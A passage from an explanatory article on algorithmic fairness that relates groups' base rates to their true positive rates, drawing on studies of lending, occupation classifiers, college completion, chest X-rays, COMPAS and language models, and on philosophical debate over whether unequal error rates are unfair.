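In the lending example, most of the extra errors come from closing the last part of the gap. Reducing the limit from 0.10 to 0.05 adds about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, and reducing it from 0.05 to 0 adds about 0.3. Zeng and colleagues proved that, for optimal classifiers under their constraints, each further cut of the same size reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Developers therefore have a reason to leave a small gap, and the original order survives when they do.

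The cost does not fall evenly. If the lender makes all four TPRs equal, the numbers of loans per 100 members of each group change as follows:

| Group | Change in loans to people who repay | Change in loans to people who default |
|---|---|---|
| P | −4.3 | −3.2 |
| Q | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| R | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| S | +2.7 | +4.0 |

In total, repayers in P and Q lose more loans than repayers in R and S gain. Lowering the better-off group's performance to achieve equality is called levelling down, a problem that Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell examined in 2023. The example is only partly levelling down, because S benefits.

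The lender could instead level up by requiring from everybody only the credit history it originally required from P. All four groups would then have a TPR of 0.84, and nobody in P would be worse off. The FPR would be 0.16 in every group, more than three times its original value in S, and 15.9% of predictions would be wrong. Whether that is better depends on how much lending to someone who defaults harms the lender and the borrower.

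Levelling up is harder under equalized odds, because lowering a group's threshold also raises its FPR. If a model predicts outcomes much better in one group than in another, the groups' ROC curves differ, and the model can equalise both rates only at a point every group can reach. Cruz and Hardt note that this can make predictions less accurate than they could be for all groups but one, because the model has to make some predictions at random for the groups it predicts better. In one of their examples, a tolerance of 0.05 removed the need for random predictions.

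### Removing information about the group

Another approach is to train a neural network so that its internal representation contains no information about the group. The representation then has the same distribution in every group, and so do the scores the network calculates from it, which makes selection rates equal at any threshold. But if base rates differ, a useful classifier with equal selection rates must have unequal TPRs, unequal FPRs or both.

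Requiring equal selection rates can reverse the order. If P and S are equally large, the most accurate classifier that meets this constraint approves about 31% of each group. Its TPR is 0.59 in P and 0.86 in S, so the group with the lower base rate now has the higher TPR. The gap is 27 points, up from 22 before the correction.

Parikh and colleagues tested this approach on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They used both the original data and altered versions with half of the positives removed from the group with the lower base rate, which in most cases made the base rates more unequal. On the altered versions, they compared ordinary training with two kinds of alignment, one that removed group information across everyone and one that removed it separately among people with the same label. The table shows the gap in equalized odds, averaged over three runs.

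| Outcome | Difference in base rates | Ordinary training | Removed across everyone | Removed within each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| High-level occupation (Dutch census) | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| High crime rate | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Credit default | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
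| Edema | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Removing group information across the whole population made selection rates nearly equal in all seven tasks but widened the error gap in four of them. The effect grew as base rates diverged. In the Dutch census, the gap was 0.27 with the original base rates and 0.31 after Parikh and colleagues removed half the positives. In COMPAS, it was 0.11 after they removed half the positives and 0.20 after they removed three-quarters. The method also made predictions worse, lowering the AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 in the five tabular datasets.

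The strength of the correction may explain the exceptions. For edema, the error gap was 0.10 under ordinary training, 0.02 at medium alignment strength and 0.05 at the highest. For cardiomegaly, the gaps were 0.09, 0.01 and 0.05. Overcorrection would produce this pattern, because the gap would close and then reopen in the other direction. But the reported gaps are absolute values, so they do not show which group had the higher rates.

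A small gap can also be the result of levelling down, where the model almost stops making positive predictions. In the Adult data, the gap after removing group information was 0.40 at the threshold that best separated positives from negatives, but 0.06 at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.5 the model predicted few high earners in either group, and its accuracy of 78% was about what it would have achieved by predicting none.

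Removing group information within each label worked better, as the theory predicts, because this method is designed to equalize TPRs and FPRs directly. It did not work better on the crime data, probably because the test set was small. The AUC fell by at most 0.03, but the scores became less well calibrated in most tasks. In the Adult data, the gap between the average score and the actual base rate differed between the groups by 0.02 before the removal and by 0.15 after it.

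Parikh and colleagues retrained the last part of a network on the Dutch data with a penalty on differences between groups in the average score of people with the same label. For the positives, this is a penalty on the gap in soft TPRs. A strong penalty removed the differences in average scores, but the equalized odds gap at the chosen threshold was about 0.08, compared with 0.055 under ordinary training. The scores were still spread differently around the averages. An algorithm that equalises soft TPRs can therefore leave a gap, and an order, in who gets a positive prediction.

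## Does the pattern appear in other data and in language models?

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in occupation classifiers three years before the census study. The researchers collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 people) to rapper (1,406). Each biography's first sentence named the person's occupation, so they removed it and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

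They tried three ways of representing the text, each with and without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". For every occupation, they subtracted the men's TPR from the women's and correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation.

| Representation of the text | Correlation with names and pronouns | Correlation without |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (which words occur) | 0.85 | 0.74 |
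| Average of word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Removing names and pronouns made the gaps smaller and left accuracy about the same, but the remaining gaps still followed the share of women.

In the results for the bag-of-words classifier with names and pronouns, whichever gender was the minority in an occupation tended to have the lower TPR. A correlation alone does not show this, because the gap could rise with the share of women and still be negative in every occupation.

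### The compounding theorem

De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that such gaps reduce a minority's share of the people a classifier correctly identifies. If women make up less than half of an occupation and have a lower TPR than men, their share of the true positives is smaller than their share of the occupation.

The proof takes one step. Out of everyone in the occupation, the classifier correctly identifies a share π · TPR<sub>women</sub> who are women and a share (1 − π) · TPR<sub>men</sub> who are men. Dividing the first by the second gives

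women per man among true positives = π/(1 − π) × TPR<sub>women</sub>/TPR<sub>men</sub>

The last factor is below 1, so there are fewer women per man among the true positives than in the occupation. This holds for any π. The condition that π is below 0.5 only ensures that the change widens an existing imbalance.

For example, 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data were women. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. If a recruiter repeated this five times with the same TPRs, each time keeping only the surgeons it recognised, the share of women would fall to about 4%. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which the TPR gap also widened as the share of women fell. The simulation assumes that the gap changes with gender balance within an occupation as it does between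 occupations, which they could not confirm with their data.

The theorem also doesn't cover false positives. A recruiter who searches for surgeons sees everyone classified as a surgeon, including some physicians and professors, so the share of women in that list could be higher or lower than 11.6%.

### How the share of women relates to the base rate

The share of women among surgeons is not the base rate used in the census study, which would be the share of women who are surgeons. Bayes' rule connects the two:

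women's base rate / men's base rate = π/(1 − π) × (men in the data / women in the data)

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) used a random sample of 30,000 of the test biographies, of which 46.1% were about women. Given that share, the base rate for "surgeon" is about one-fifth as high for women as for men. Women have a higher base rate than men in any occupation where they account for more than 46.1% of the biographies.

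The two measures therefore nearly always give the same result here for which gender is underrepresented in an occupation. They would differ more often in less balanced data. If only 10% of the biographies were about women, an occupation that was 30% female would count as dominated by men, although women would be almost four times as likely as men to have it.

Each occupation provides only one pair of groups, so Kendall's tau is of little use here. The evidence is the consistency of the pattern across 28 occupations. Because the data cover only two genders, they don't show how a longer list of subgroups would rank within one task.

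### Why removing names and pronouns was not enough

De-Arteaga and colleagues pointed out that if women's and men's biographies in the same occupation differed only in names and pronouns, removing these would make the TPRs equal. This is the label-shift guarantee for group-blind models. To test whether the biographies differed in other ways, they trained classifiers to guess gender from the stripped text, using equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations. The classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the biographies did differ in other ways. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" were most predictive of gender.

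They also swapped only the gendered words in the test biographies. This changed 4.6% to 12.2% of the predictions, depending on the representation. For instance, the classifiers predicted "model" as the occupation of some female rappers until the words were swapped. So the classifiers were using gender itself as evidence of occupation, as a group-aware model would.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the same biographies with the pronouns removed. The share of women in each occupation's training data predicted the ratio of women's to men's TPRs better than BERT's associations between pronouns and occupations before fine-tuning did. But when they balanced the genders within occupations, the TPR ratios hardly changed. Full balancing makes the two genders' base rates equal in the training data, so those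 base rates cannot be the whole cause of the gaps. Removing the 75 words closest in meaning to "he" and "she" did reduce the gaps, which suggests that BERT relied on differences in wording that remained after balancing.

### College completion

For three or more groups, there are data on American students who attended four-year colleges. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, trained models to predict who would complete a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school. These are the results for a random forest, averaged over 30 divisions of the data:

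| Group | Base rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| White | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Black | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

Tau is 0.67, which is weak evidence with only four groups. The ranking within each half of the table could also easily change, because Asian and white students have almost the same base rate, and Black and Hispanic students have almost the same TPR. The evidence is stronger that the two groups with high base rates have higher TPRs than the two with low base rates, since that gap is clear. Most of the earlier research that Gándara and colleagues reviewed also found that, among students who succeeded, models more often predicted failure for those from racial minorities.

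The gap in FPR is about three times as large as the gap in TPR. The model predicted graduation more often for Asian and white students, both among those who went on to graduate and among those who didn't. A common threshold produces this pattern when scores are generally higher in some groups. Excluding race may not change this much. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec found in 2021 that racial gaps in dropout predictions largely persisted whether or not the model used sensitive attributes.

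Gándara and colleagues tried four methods of reducing the gaps, and none removed them completely. Reweighting the training data barely reduced them. The method that worked best was of the same type as RDC, one of the algorithms in the census study.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images allow a sharper test, because the same patient group can have a high base rate for one label and a low one for another. Glocker, Jones and colleagues trained neural networks on two hospital datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They analysed two labels, "no finding" (no sign of disease) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and set one threshold for all patients. The table lists values for white, Asian and Black patients, in that order, with base rates from the test sets.

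| Dataset and label | Base rates | TPRs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, no finding | 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 | 0.79, 0.80, 0.84 | 1 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | 0.41, 0.44, 0.33 | 0.77, 0.78, 0.71 | 1 |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | 0.29, 0.32, 0.36 | 0.75, 0.74, 0.80 | 0.33 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | 0.27, 0.28, 0.17 | 0.84, 0.84, 0.79 | 0.67 |

White and Asian patients have such similar rates that their order means little. In both datasets, Black patients have the highest base rate and TPR for "no finding" and the lowest base rate and TPR for pleural effusion. A network that was just worse at reading Black patients' X-rays would not produce this reversal. The AUCs were also similar across the groups. The two labels are mutually exclusive, so their results are not independent.

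Race was not an input, but a network can detect it from an X-ray. Glocker and colleagues trained further networks to predict race and sex as well as disease. This widened the gap between the highest and lowest TPR in three of the four cases. The largest increase was for pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, from 0.05 to 0.12. Black patients stayed at the same end of the TPR ranking each time. This is some evidence that information about race strengthens the link between base rates and TPRs, as the theory of group-aware models predicts.

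Another experiment suggests that differences between the patients explain part of the TPR gaps. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets so that the racial groups had similar ages and equal base rates. In CheXpert, the TPR gap for "no finding" shrank from 0.05 to 0.02, but the gap for pleural effusion stayed at about 0.08. Changing only the number of positives in a group would not change its TPR at a fixed threshold, so the reduction probably comes from matching the groups by age. Black patients in CheXpert were several years younger on average than the others.

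The disparities in each test set also stayed much the same when the network had been trained on the other dataset. Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign that the disparities came from the test patients rather than from bias in the models. But Black patients had the highest rate of "no finding" and the lowest rate of effusion in both training sets, so a network could have learned that association from either one.

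*CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of chest X-rays, found a much weaker pattern. It correlated each subgroup's TPR gap with its share of the patients who had each disease, the same kind of measure as in *Bias in Bios*. Most of the 33 correlations were positive, but only six were statistically significant. The test was strict, since with 14 labels and a correction for 33 comparisons, a correlation had to reach about 0.76 to be significant. Still, some individual results are hard to reconcile with a close link. In one dataset, women made up 45% of the patients with each of three conditions, yet their TPR was 16 points below men's for one condition and 5 points above it for another.

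### A cancer model that does not fit

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues studied 4,230 patients in California after bowel cancer surgery. They built one model that excluded race and ethnicity and one that included them, and flagged every patient whose predicted risk of recurrence was above 5%.

| Group | Recurrence within three years | TPR without race | TPR with race |
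|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.8% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| White | 9.5% | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Without race, white patients had the lowest base rate and the highest TPR, and tau was −0.33. With race it was 0.

This looks like outcome shift, where people with similar features have different risks. For example, the groups had similar mixes of cancer stages, but the cancer returned less often in white patients. A model that ignores race will tend to underestimate the risk of the other groups and miss more of their recurrences. Adding race lowered the TPR for white patients and raised it for the other three groups. These changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but the resulting order of TPRs does not follow the base rates.

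However, these numbers are noisy. Only about 60 of the Asian and Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of these patients that the first model missed ran from 2% to 19%. The low threshold also flagged most patients in every group, so the TPRs could not differ much.

### COMPAS and credit

In the X-ray data, a high TPR for "no finding" is not an advantage. Black patients also had the highest FPR for that label, so the model was more likely to miss disease in them. COMPAS has the same structure with only two groups. ProPublica, the news organisation whose 2016 investigation made the score controversial, counted medium and high scores as predictions that a defendant would reoffend:

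| Positive label | Group | Base rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | Black | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Reoffended | White | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Did not reoffend | Black | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Did not reoffend | White | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Switching the label reverses both rankings, but Black defendants are disadvantaged under either label. A tau of 1 is weak evidence here, because two rankings of two groups would agree by chance half the time.

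Base rates may not account for the whole gap. *Reevaluating COMPAS* compared each group's average predicted risk with its actual reoffending rate and found significant discrepancies by all four of its measures, although COMPAS satisfies a weak form of calibration.

Evidence on credit is even more limited. The credit data that Ceccon and colleagues used cover only two age groups, and the older group had both the higher base rate and the higher TPR. There do not seem to be published base rates and TPRs for three or more groups of borrowers.

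### Language models that guess occupations

A language model can classify people zero-shot, meaning from instructions alone, without training on labelled examples from the dataset. Any link to base rates must then come from another source, most likely the model's training text.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, tested this with four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They took 135 women's and 135 men's biographies from each of the 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios*, with names and pronouns removed. They inserted each of 470 first names into every biography and asked the models for the person's occupation, which took more than 3.5 million prompts per model.

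Every name appeared in the same biographies, so all names had the same base rates and the same supporting evidence. Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians more often when they had names common among women (a correlation of 0.68 between TPR and the share of women with the name) and pastors more often when they had men's names (−0.55). In the original data, 93% of the dietitians and 24% of the pastors were women. The TPRs for these two occupations therefore followed their gender balance in the original data, although the test had no such imbalance. Some other occupations did not show this pattern.

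This is the clearest evidence that an order can carry over from a model's earlier training. But the biographies came from the public web, so that training may have included some of them, and all four models are small by current standards.

The gender associations a language model learns may also differ from real base rates. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) had a model write stories about workers without specifying their gender. Before any further training, the model made the workers female more often than US labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of 84 occupations. A classifier with the same bias could have a higher TPR for women in some occupations where men have the higher base rate. Even then, the TPR gap could still rise with the share of women across occupations.

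Average figures can hide this pattern. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1 identified the occupations of 76% of women and 69% of men. The overall TPR gap was about 6 points, but the root-mean-square gap across occupations was 28.5. This measure gives large gaps more weight, and gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Checking whether the gaps follow the share of women in each occupation would require the gap for each one.

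### Language models on census and court data

For census-style predictions, researchers have mostly reported the size of the gap between two groups. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared a zero-shot language model with an ordinary trained model. The table gives the TPR gap between men and women.

| Data | Trained model | Zero-shot language model |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
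| COMPAS | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Credit | 0.01 | 0.19 |

A model that never trained on a dataset can therefore have a larger TPR gap on it than one that did. These figures do not show which sex had the higher TPR, so they cannot show whether base rates predict the order.

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that, without examples in the prompt, small language models performed at chance on the Adult data and had negligible racial gaps. Adding labelled examples improved their accuracy and introduced racial gaps in every model. The models may have learned the groups' base rates from the examples, or they may only have learned to predict income, which is enough to create gaps when the groups' risk distributions differ.

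The five census tasks from the 2022 study are also available as questions for language models. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) tested 17 models on the income task, using 160,000 people from across the United States. The larger models ranked people by income about as well as conventional methods, with AUCs of around 0.85, but their scores were badly calibrated, so the formula that ties the soft TPR to the base rate does not apply to those scores. With a common threshold, the order of subgroup TPRs could still follow the order of base rates, because the likelihood-ratio argument only requires scores to rise with true risk in the same way for everyone. Two of the models failed this condition because they gave Black people lower scores than others who were equally likely to have a high income. Most of the rest showed no striking difference between racial groups.

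*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) used the same income task with five racial groups and four language models, including GPT-4o. It measured how much accuracy each model lost in exchange for fairness. The models' predictions would be enough to calculate a tau, but nobody seems to have published one for a language model on census data.

### Résumé screening

Studies of résumé screening usually lack the labels needed to calculate a TPR. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), language models evaluated 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was typical of Black or white Americans. This design can detect unequal treatment, but it cannot test whether TPRs follow base rates, because nobody knows which candidates deserved the job and the matching makes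 the two groups equally qualified.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers rarely have résumés that language models have not seen in training and whose correct ranking is known. They constructed résumés for particular jobs so that one candidate was better than another. Researchers could use résumés like these to vary how many strong candidates each group contains and calculate each group's TPR.

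## Does a matching order show that the model is unfair?

Even when a model applies the same rule to every subgroup, the subgroups' TPRs can fall in the same order as their base rates. Philosophers, legal scholars and statisticians disagree about whether such a model can be unfair.

Suppose the earlier groups J and K are loan applicants and the positive label means repaying the loan. The lender's model gives each applicant a calibrated score of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and the lender approves those who score above 0.6.

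| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who score 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants who score 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Applicants who score 0.2 | 20 | 50 |
| Base rate | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| TPR | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| FPR | 0.24 | 0.07 |

J ranks first on both base rate and TPR, and the moral question would be the same for a longer ranking.

### Qualified people whom the lender rejects

The lender rejects 25 of the 41 people in K who would repay (61%), compared with 19 of the 59 in J (32%). Someone in K who would have repaid can complain that equally qualified people in J had a better chance of a loan. This complaint motivates equal opportunity. In *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, Stewart (2024) names the philosopher David Gray Grant as a defender of a version of equalized odds.

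The complaint deserves to be taken seriously, partly because disadvantage can make qualified people look unqualified. Someone from a poor family may have no savings and a short credit history but still be sure to repay. If K contains more people like this, the gaps in the lender's evidence hurt its repayers more, even if the lender treats people with the same score alike.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman is more cautious. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) separates what a decision-maker should believe from what they should do. A calibrated score helps them judge what to believe, but what they should do also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Hellman gives the example of a doctor who thought it very unlikely that a bat had infected a baby with rabies, but recommended treatment anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. Hellman considers errors more relevant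 to fairness than calibration is, because fairness is usually about how people act.

Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. It is 0.76 in J and 0.11 in K, which makes it look as if the lender worries much more about bad loans to K. Hellman compares this to a jury that treats defendants unequally by convicting white defendants only if their guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants if they are more likely guilty than not.

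However, Hellman accepts that the appearance can be misleading. The lender in the example used a threshold of 0.6 for everyone, and the ratios differ only because J and K have different numbers of people at each score. Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a reason to investigate whether the data are biased and whether an earlier injustice caused the difference in base rates, especially if one of the groups has suffered discrimination. On this view, unequal ratios do not themselves amount to unfairness, so a matching order would justify an investigation but would not by itself show that the model is unfair.

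### The case against equalising error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel think decision-makers should treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates they can get. The lender does this. Every repayer it rejects in K has a score of 0.5 or 0.2, and it also rejects everyone in J with those scores. The TPRs differ because a larger share of K's repayers have low scores, which is the problem of infra-marginality described earlier.

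Equalising the TPRs would require treating people with the same score differently. The lender could approve 24 of the 30 people in K who score 0.5, which would raise K's TPR to 0.68. People in J who score 0.5 would still be rejected, and could now complain that it was because of their group. Half of the 24 new borrowers would default, which could leave them worse off than if they had never borrowed.

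The lender could instead reject about 21 of the 50 people in J who score 0.8. This would lower J's TPR to 0.39, but about 17 of the people rejected would have repaid, and nobody in K would gain. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that equalising error rates can harm members of every group.

K's repayers may still have a complaint despite these harms. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) discusses when a fairness metric is appropriate separately from whether it is morally right to use an algorithm to achieve it. The lender might owe K's repayers something other than a lower threshold. Hellman, for instance, thinks the most promising remedy is more accurate predictions, which reduce both kinds of error and the differences between groups.

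The defence of a single threshold also depends on how the lender produced the scores. Imagine a second lender that ignores all individual information about K's 100 members and gives each of them a score of 0.41. The scores are still calibrated, and the threshold is 0.6 for everyone. But K's TPR is now 0, because the lender rejects everyone in K, including the 20 people whose chance of repaying is 80%.

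Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about redlining, in which a bank judges minority applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. They conclude that calibration is only a weak guarantee of fairness. Both lenders use calibrated scores and a common threshold, and J is ahead of K on both measures at each lender, although the second lender treats K much worse. To tell the lenders apart, an auditor would need to know what information each one had and whether it used that information for both groups.

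### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that a perfectly fair predictor can have large gaps in error rates. He imagines that everyone in a population receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

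In Hedden's example, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| Room | Label | People | Coins that land heads | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | 9 | heads |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | 1 | tails |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | heads |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | tails |

Half of the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the predictor identifies 9 of the 10 heads in room A and only 6 of the 10 in room B, so its TPRs are 0.9 and 0.6. The soft TPRs, FPRs, PPVs and selection rates differ too. The example satisfies calibration but violates the other ten statistical criteria that Hedden considers.

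Nobody could make better predictions from these labels, and the predictor doesn't use information about the rooms. Hedden concludes that it isn't unfair to anyone because of their room, so none of the ten criteria it violates is necessary for fairness in this sense. Hedden doesn't claim that calibration is sufficient for it.

The base rates in this example are equal, so there is no base-rate order for the TPRs to match. If the labels in room A were instead the scores from group J, and those in room B were the scores from group K, a predictor with a threshold of 0.6 would have TPRs of 0.68 in room A and 0.39 in room B. Room A would then have both the higher base rate and the higher TPR, but the predictor would be as fair as before. A matching order is therefore not enough to make a predictor unfair.

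Critics have questioned how much the example shows about predictions of human behaviour. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints, and that group fairness metrics may still be relevant for most applications. The label on a coin describes that coin, while a credit score is usually based on how often similar people repaid. Someone in K who is certain to repay can therefore get a score of 0.2 because other people defaulted.

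Marcello Di Bello and Ruobin Gong, whom Stewart quotes, make a related objection. They accept that a predictor with unequal error rates may seem fair when its scores match the true chances, but argue that the inequality may become a moral problem when the scores no longer match.

A defender of equal error rates could also define "qualified" as having a true chance above the threshold. The predictor then correctly identifies every qualified person in both rooms, so the example is no longer a counterexample. But lenders see only who repaid, not each person's true chance, so neither they nor an auditor could calculate this version of the TPR from a confusion matrix.

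The example also relies on chance. If 40 people with these coins were randomly assigned to two rooms of 20, the coins would separate this neatly about once in 69 billion attempts. Hedden's logical point still holds because it requires only one possible case. But differences between large census subgroups have causes other than chance, and those causes may include unfair treatment.

Hedden acknowledges that, unlike rooms, race and gender have been a basis for oppression and influence both people's features and their behaviour. Hedden also allows that a gap in error rates may be *prima facie* evidence of unfairness, for example because it could indicate that a model relies on group membership or a proxy for it. The strength of this evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. Hedden and Hellman therefore disagree less than it first appears,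 since both treat gaps in error rates as possible evidence of unfairness and neither thinks that the gaps are unfair in themselves.

### Base rate tracking

In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a criterion called base rate tracking, which compares whole groups. It is the criterion behind the comparison of average scores with reoffending rates in *Reevaluating COMPAS*. For J and K it requires that

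average score in J − average score in K = base rate in J − base rate in K

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, bases the criterion on the principle that a model should treat similar groups similarly, so only a proportionate difference between two groups justifies a difference in how the model treats them. Eva splits the criterion into two halves. The gap in average scores should be no larger than the gap in base rates, and no smaller. A model that predicted similar reoffending rates for women and men would violate the second half if women actually reoffended much less.

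The first lender satisfies base rate tracking, because the average scores of J and K are 0.59 and 0.41, the same as their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove that every calibrated model satisfies it in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. Base rate tracking requires average scores to follow the same order as base rates, whereas Wang and colleagues treated a matching order of base rates and TPRs as a warning sign. These views do not directly contradict each other, because base rate tracking uses the average score of everybody in a group, while the soft TPR is the average score of only the positives.

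A model can therefore satisfy base rate tracking and still have very unequal TPRs. Stewart and colleagues show how the averages are related. Write *b* for the base rate, *F* for the soft FPR and *M* for the average shortfall among positives, which is 1 minus the soft TPR. Then in each group

average score − base rate = *F* − *b*(*F* + *M*)

Base rate tracking requires the left side to be the same in every group. If *F* and *M* were also the same in every group, *b* would have to be the same too, unless *F* + *M* were zero, which means perfect prediction. So when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a model that satisfies base rate tracking must have unequal soft TPRs, unequal soft FPRs or both. Both rates differ for the first lender, where *F* is 0.46 in J and 0.32 in K, and *M* is 0.32 in J and 0.46 in K.

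Base rate tracking ignores how scores are distributed within a group. The redlining lender satisfies it because K's average score is still 0.41. A lender that shuffled the scores at random among the members of each group would also satisfy it. The criterion can detect a model that exaggerates or understates the difference between groups, but it doesn't ensure that individuals get appropriate scores.

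Eva leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios between average scores and base rates, and the choice can matter. If two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, average scores of 5/6 and 1/2 satisfy the difference version, because each is 1/6 above its group's base rate. They violate the ratio version, because the first is 1.25 times its base rate and the second is 1.5 times.

Stewart criticises the ratio version by asking what a model would look like if it satisfied a criterion for every possible way of dividing people into groups, including treating each person as a separate group. Under the difference version, everyone's score would be off by the same amount in the same direction. Repayers cannot score above 1 and defaulters cannot score below 0, so that amount must be zero, and only a perfect predictor satisfies the difference version for every grouping.

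The ratio version permits much worse models. A model that gave all repayers a score of 0.1 and all defaulters a score of 0 would satisfy it for every division, but nobody would get a loan at a threshold of 0.6. Stewart counts this against the ratio version but doesn't treat it as decisive, since a criterion could be necessary for fairness without being sufficient.

The same test shows a limitation of equalized odds. A model that satisfied it for every division would give the same score to everyone with the same outcome, but it could also give everyone the same score regardless of outcome. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a compromise called spanning, a weaker relative of calibration that is compatible with equalized odds in some cases where calibration is not.

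### What a calibrated score means for a person

People usually defend calibration by saying that it gives a score the same meaning in every group. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this reasoning fails because each person belongs to many groups.

In Hu's example, a model gives a risk score of 8 to people who differ in race, age and sex. The share of each combination that has the predicted outcome is as follows, assuming that the combinations are equally large:

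| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Black, aged 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| White, aged 35 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| White, aged 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The share is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, and for every combination of race and age. But it is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her probability of the outcome seems to be 80% if the lender considers her race or age, 67.5% if it considers her sex, and 70% if it considers all three.

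A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and it is hard to say which rate applies to them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race gives Emily's score the right meaning only if race is the right class for her, which defenders of calibration assume without argument. Calibrating a model for more subgroups can make it more accurate, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

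This weakens the defence that the first lender treats similarly risky people similarly. That defence holds only if everyone who scores 0.5 really is similarly risky. If some people in K with that score are almost certain to repay and others are almost certain to default, a lender with better information would treat them differently.

However, Hu's argument does not show that unequal TPRs are unfair. K's TPR of 0.39 is also an average over different people. The lender approves every repayer in K who scores 0.8 and rejects every repayer who scores 0.5 or 0.2, so no repayer has a 0.39 chance of approval given their score. Hu argues more generally that no statistical criterion can establish that a model treated someone unfairly because of their membership in one particular group.

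Hu also objects to Eva's focus on group averages. In an example of Eva's, a model predicts drivers' accident risk from their credit scores:

| Drivers | Actual accident rate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

If the four groups are equally large, young and old drivers have the same average accident rate and the same average prediction. Eva therefore considers the model fair to both age groups. But old drivers with good credit get the same prediction as young drivers who have 1.5 times as many accidents. Hu doubts that it would console those old drivers to learn that lenient predictions for old drivers with bad credit make up for this.

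The objection is especially relevant to intersectional subgroups. Eva anticipates it and argues that demanding fairness for every conceivable group is too strict, and that society should decide which groups matter. That is reasonable for arbitrary groups, but it leaves open whether combinations such as married women with a disability should count.

### Which people to compare

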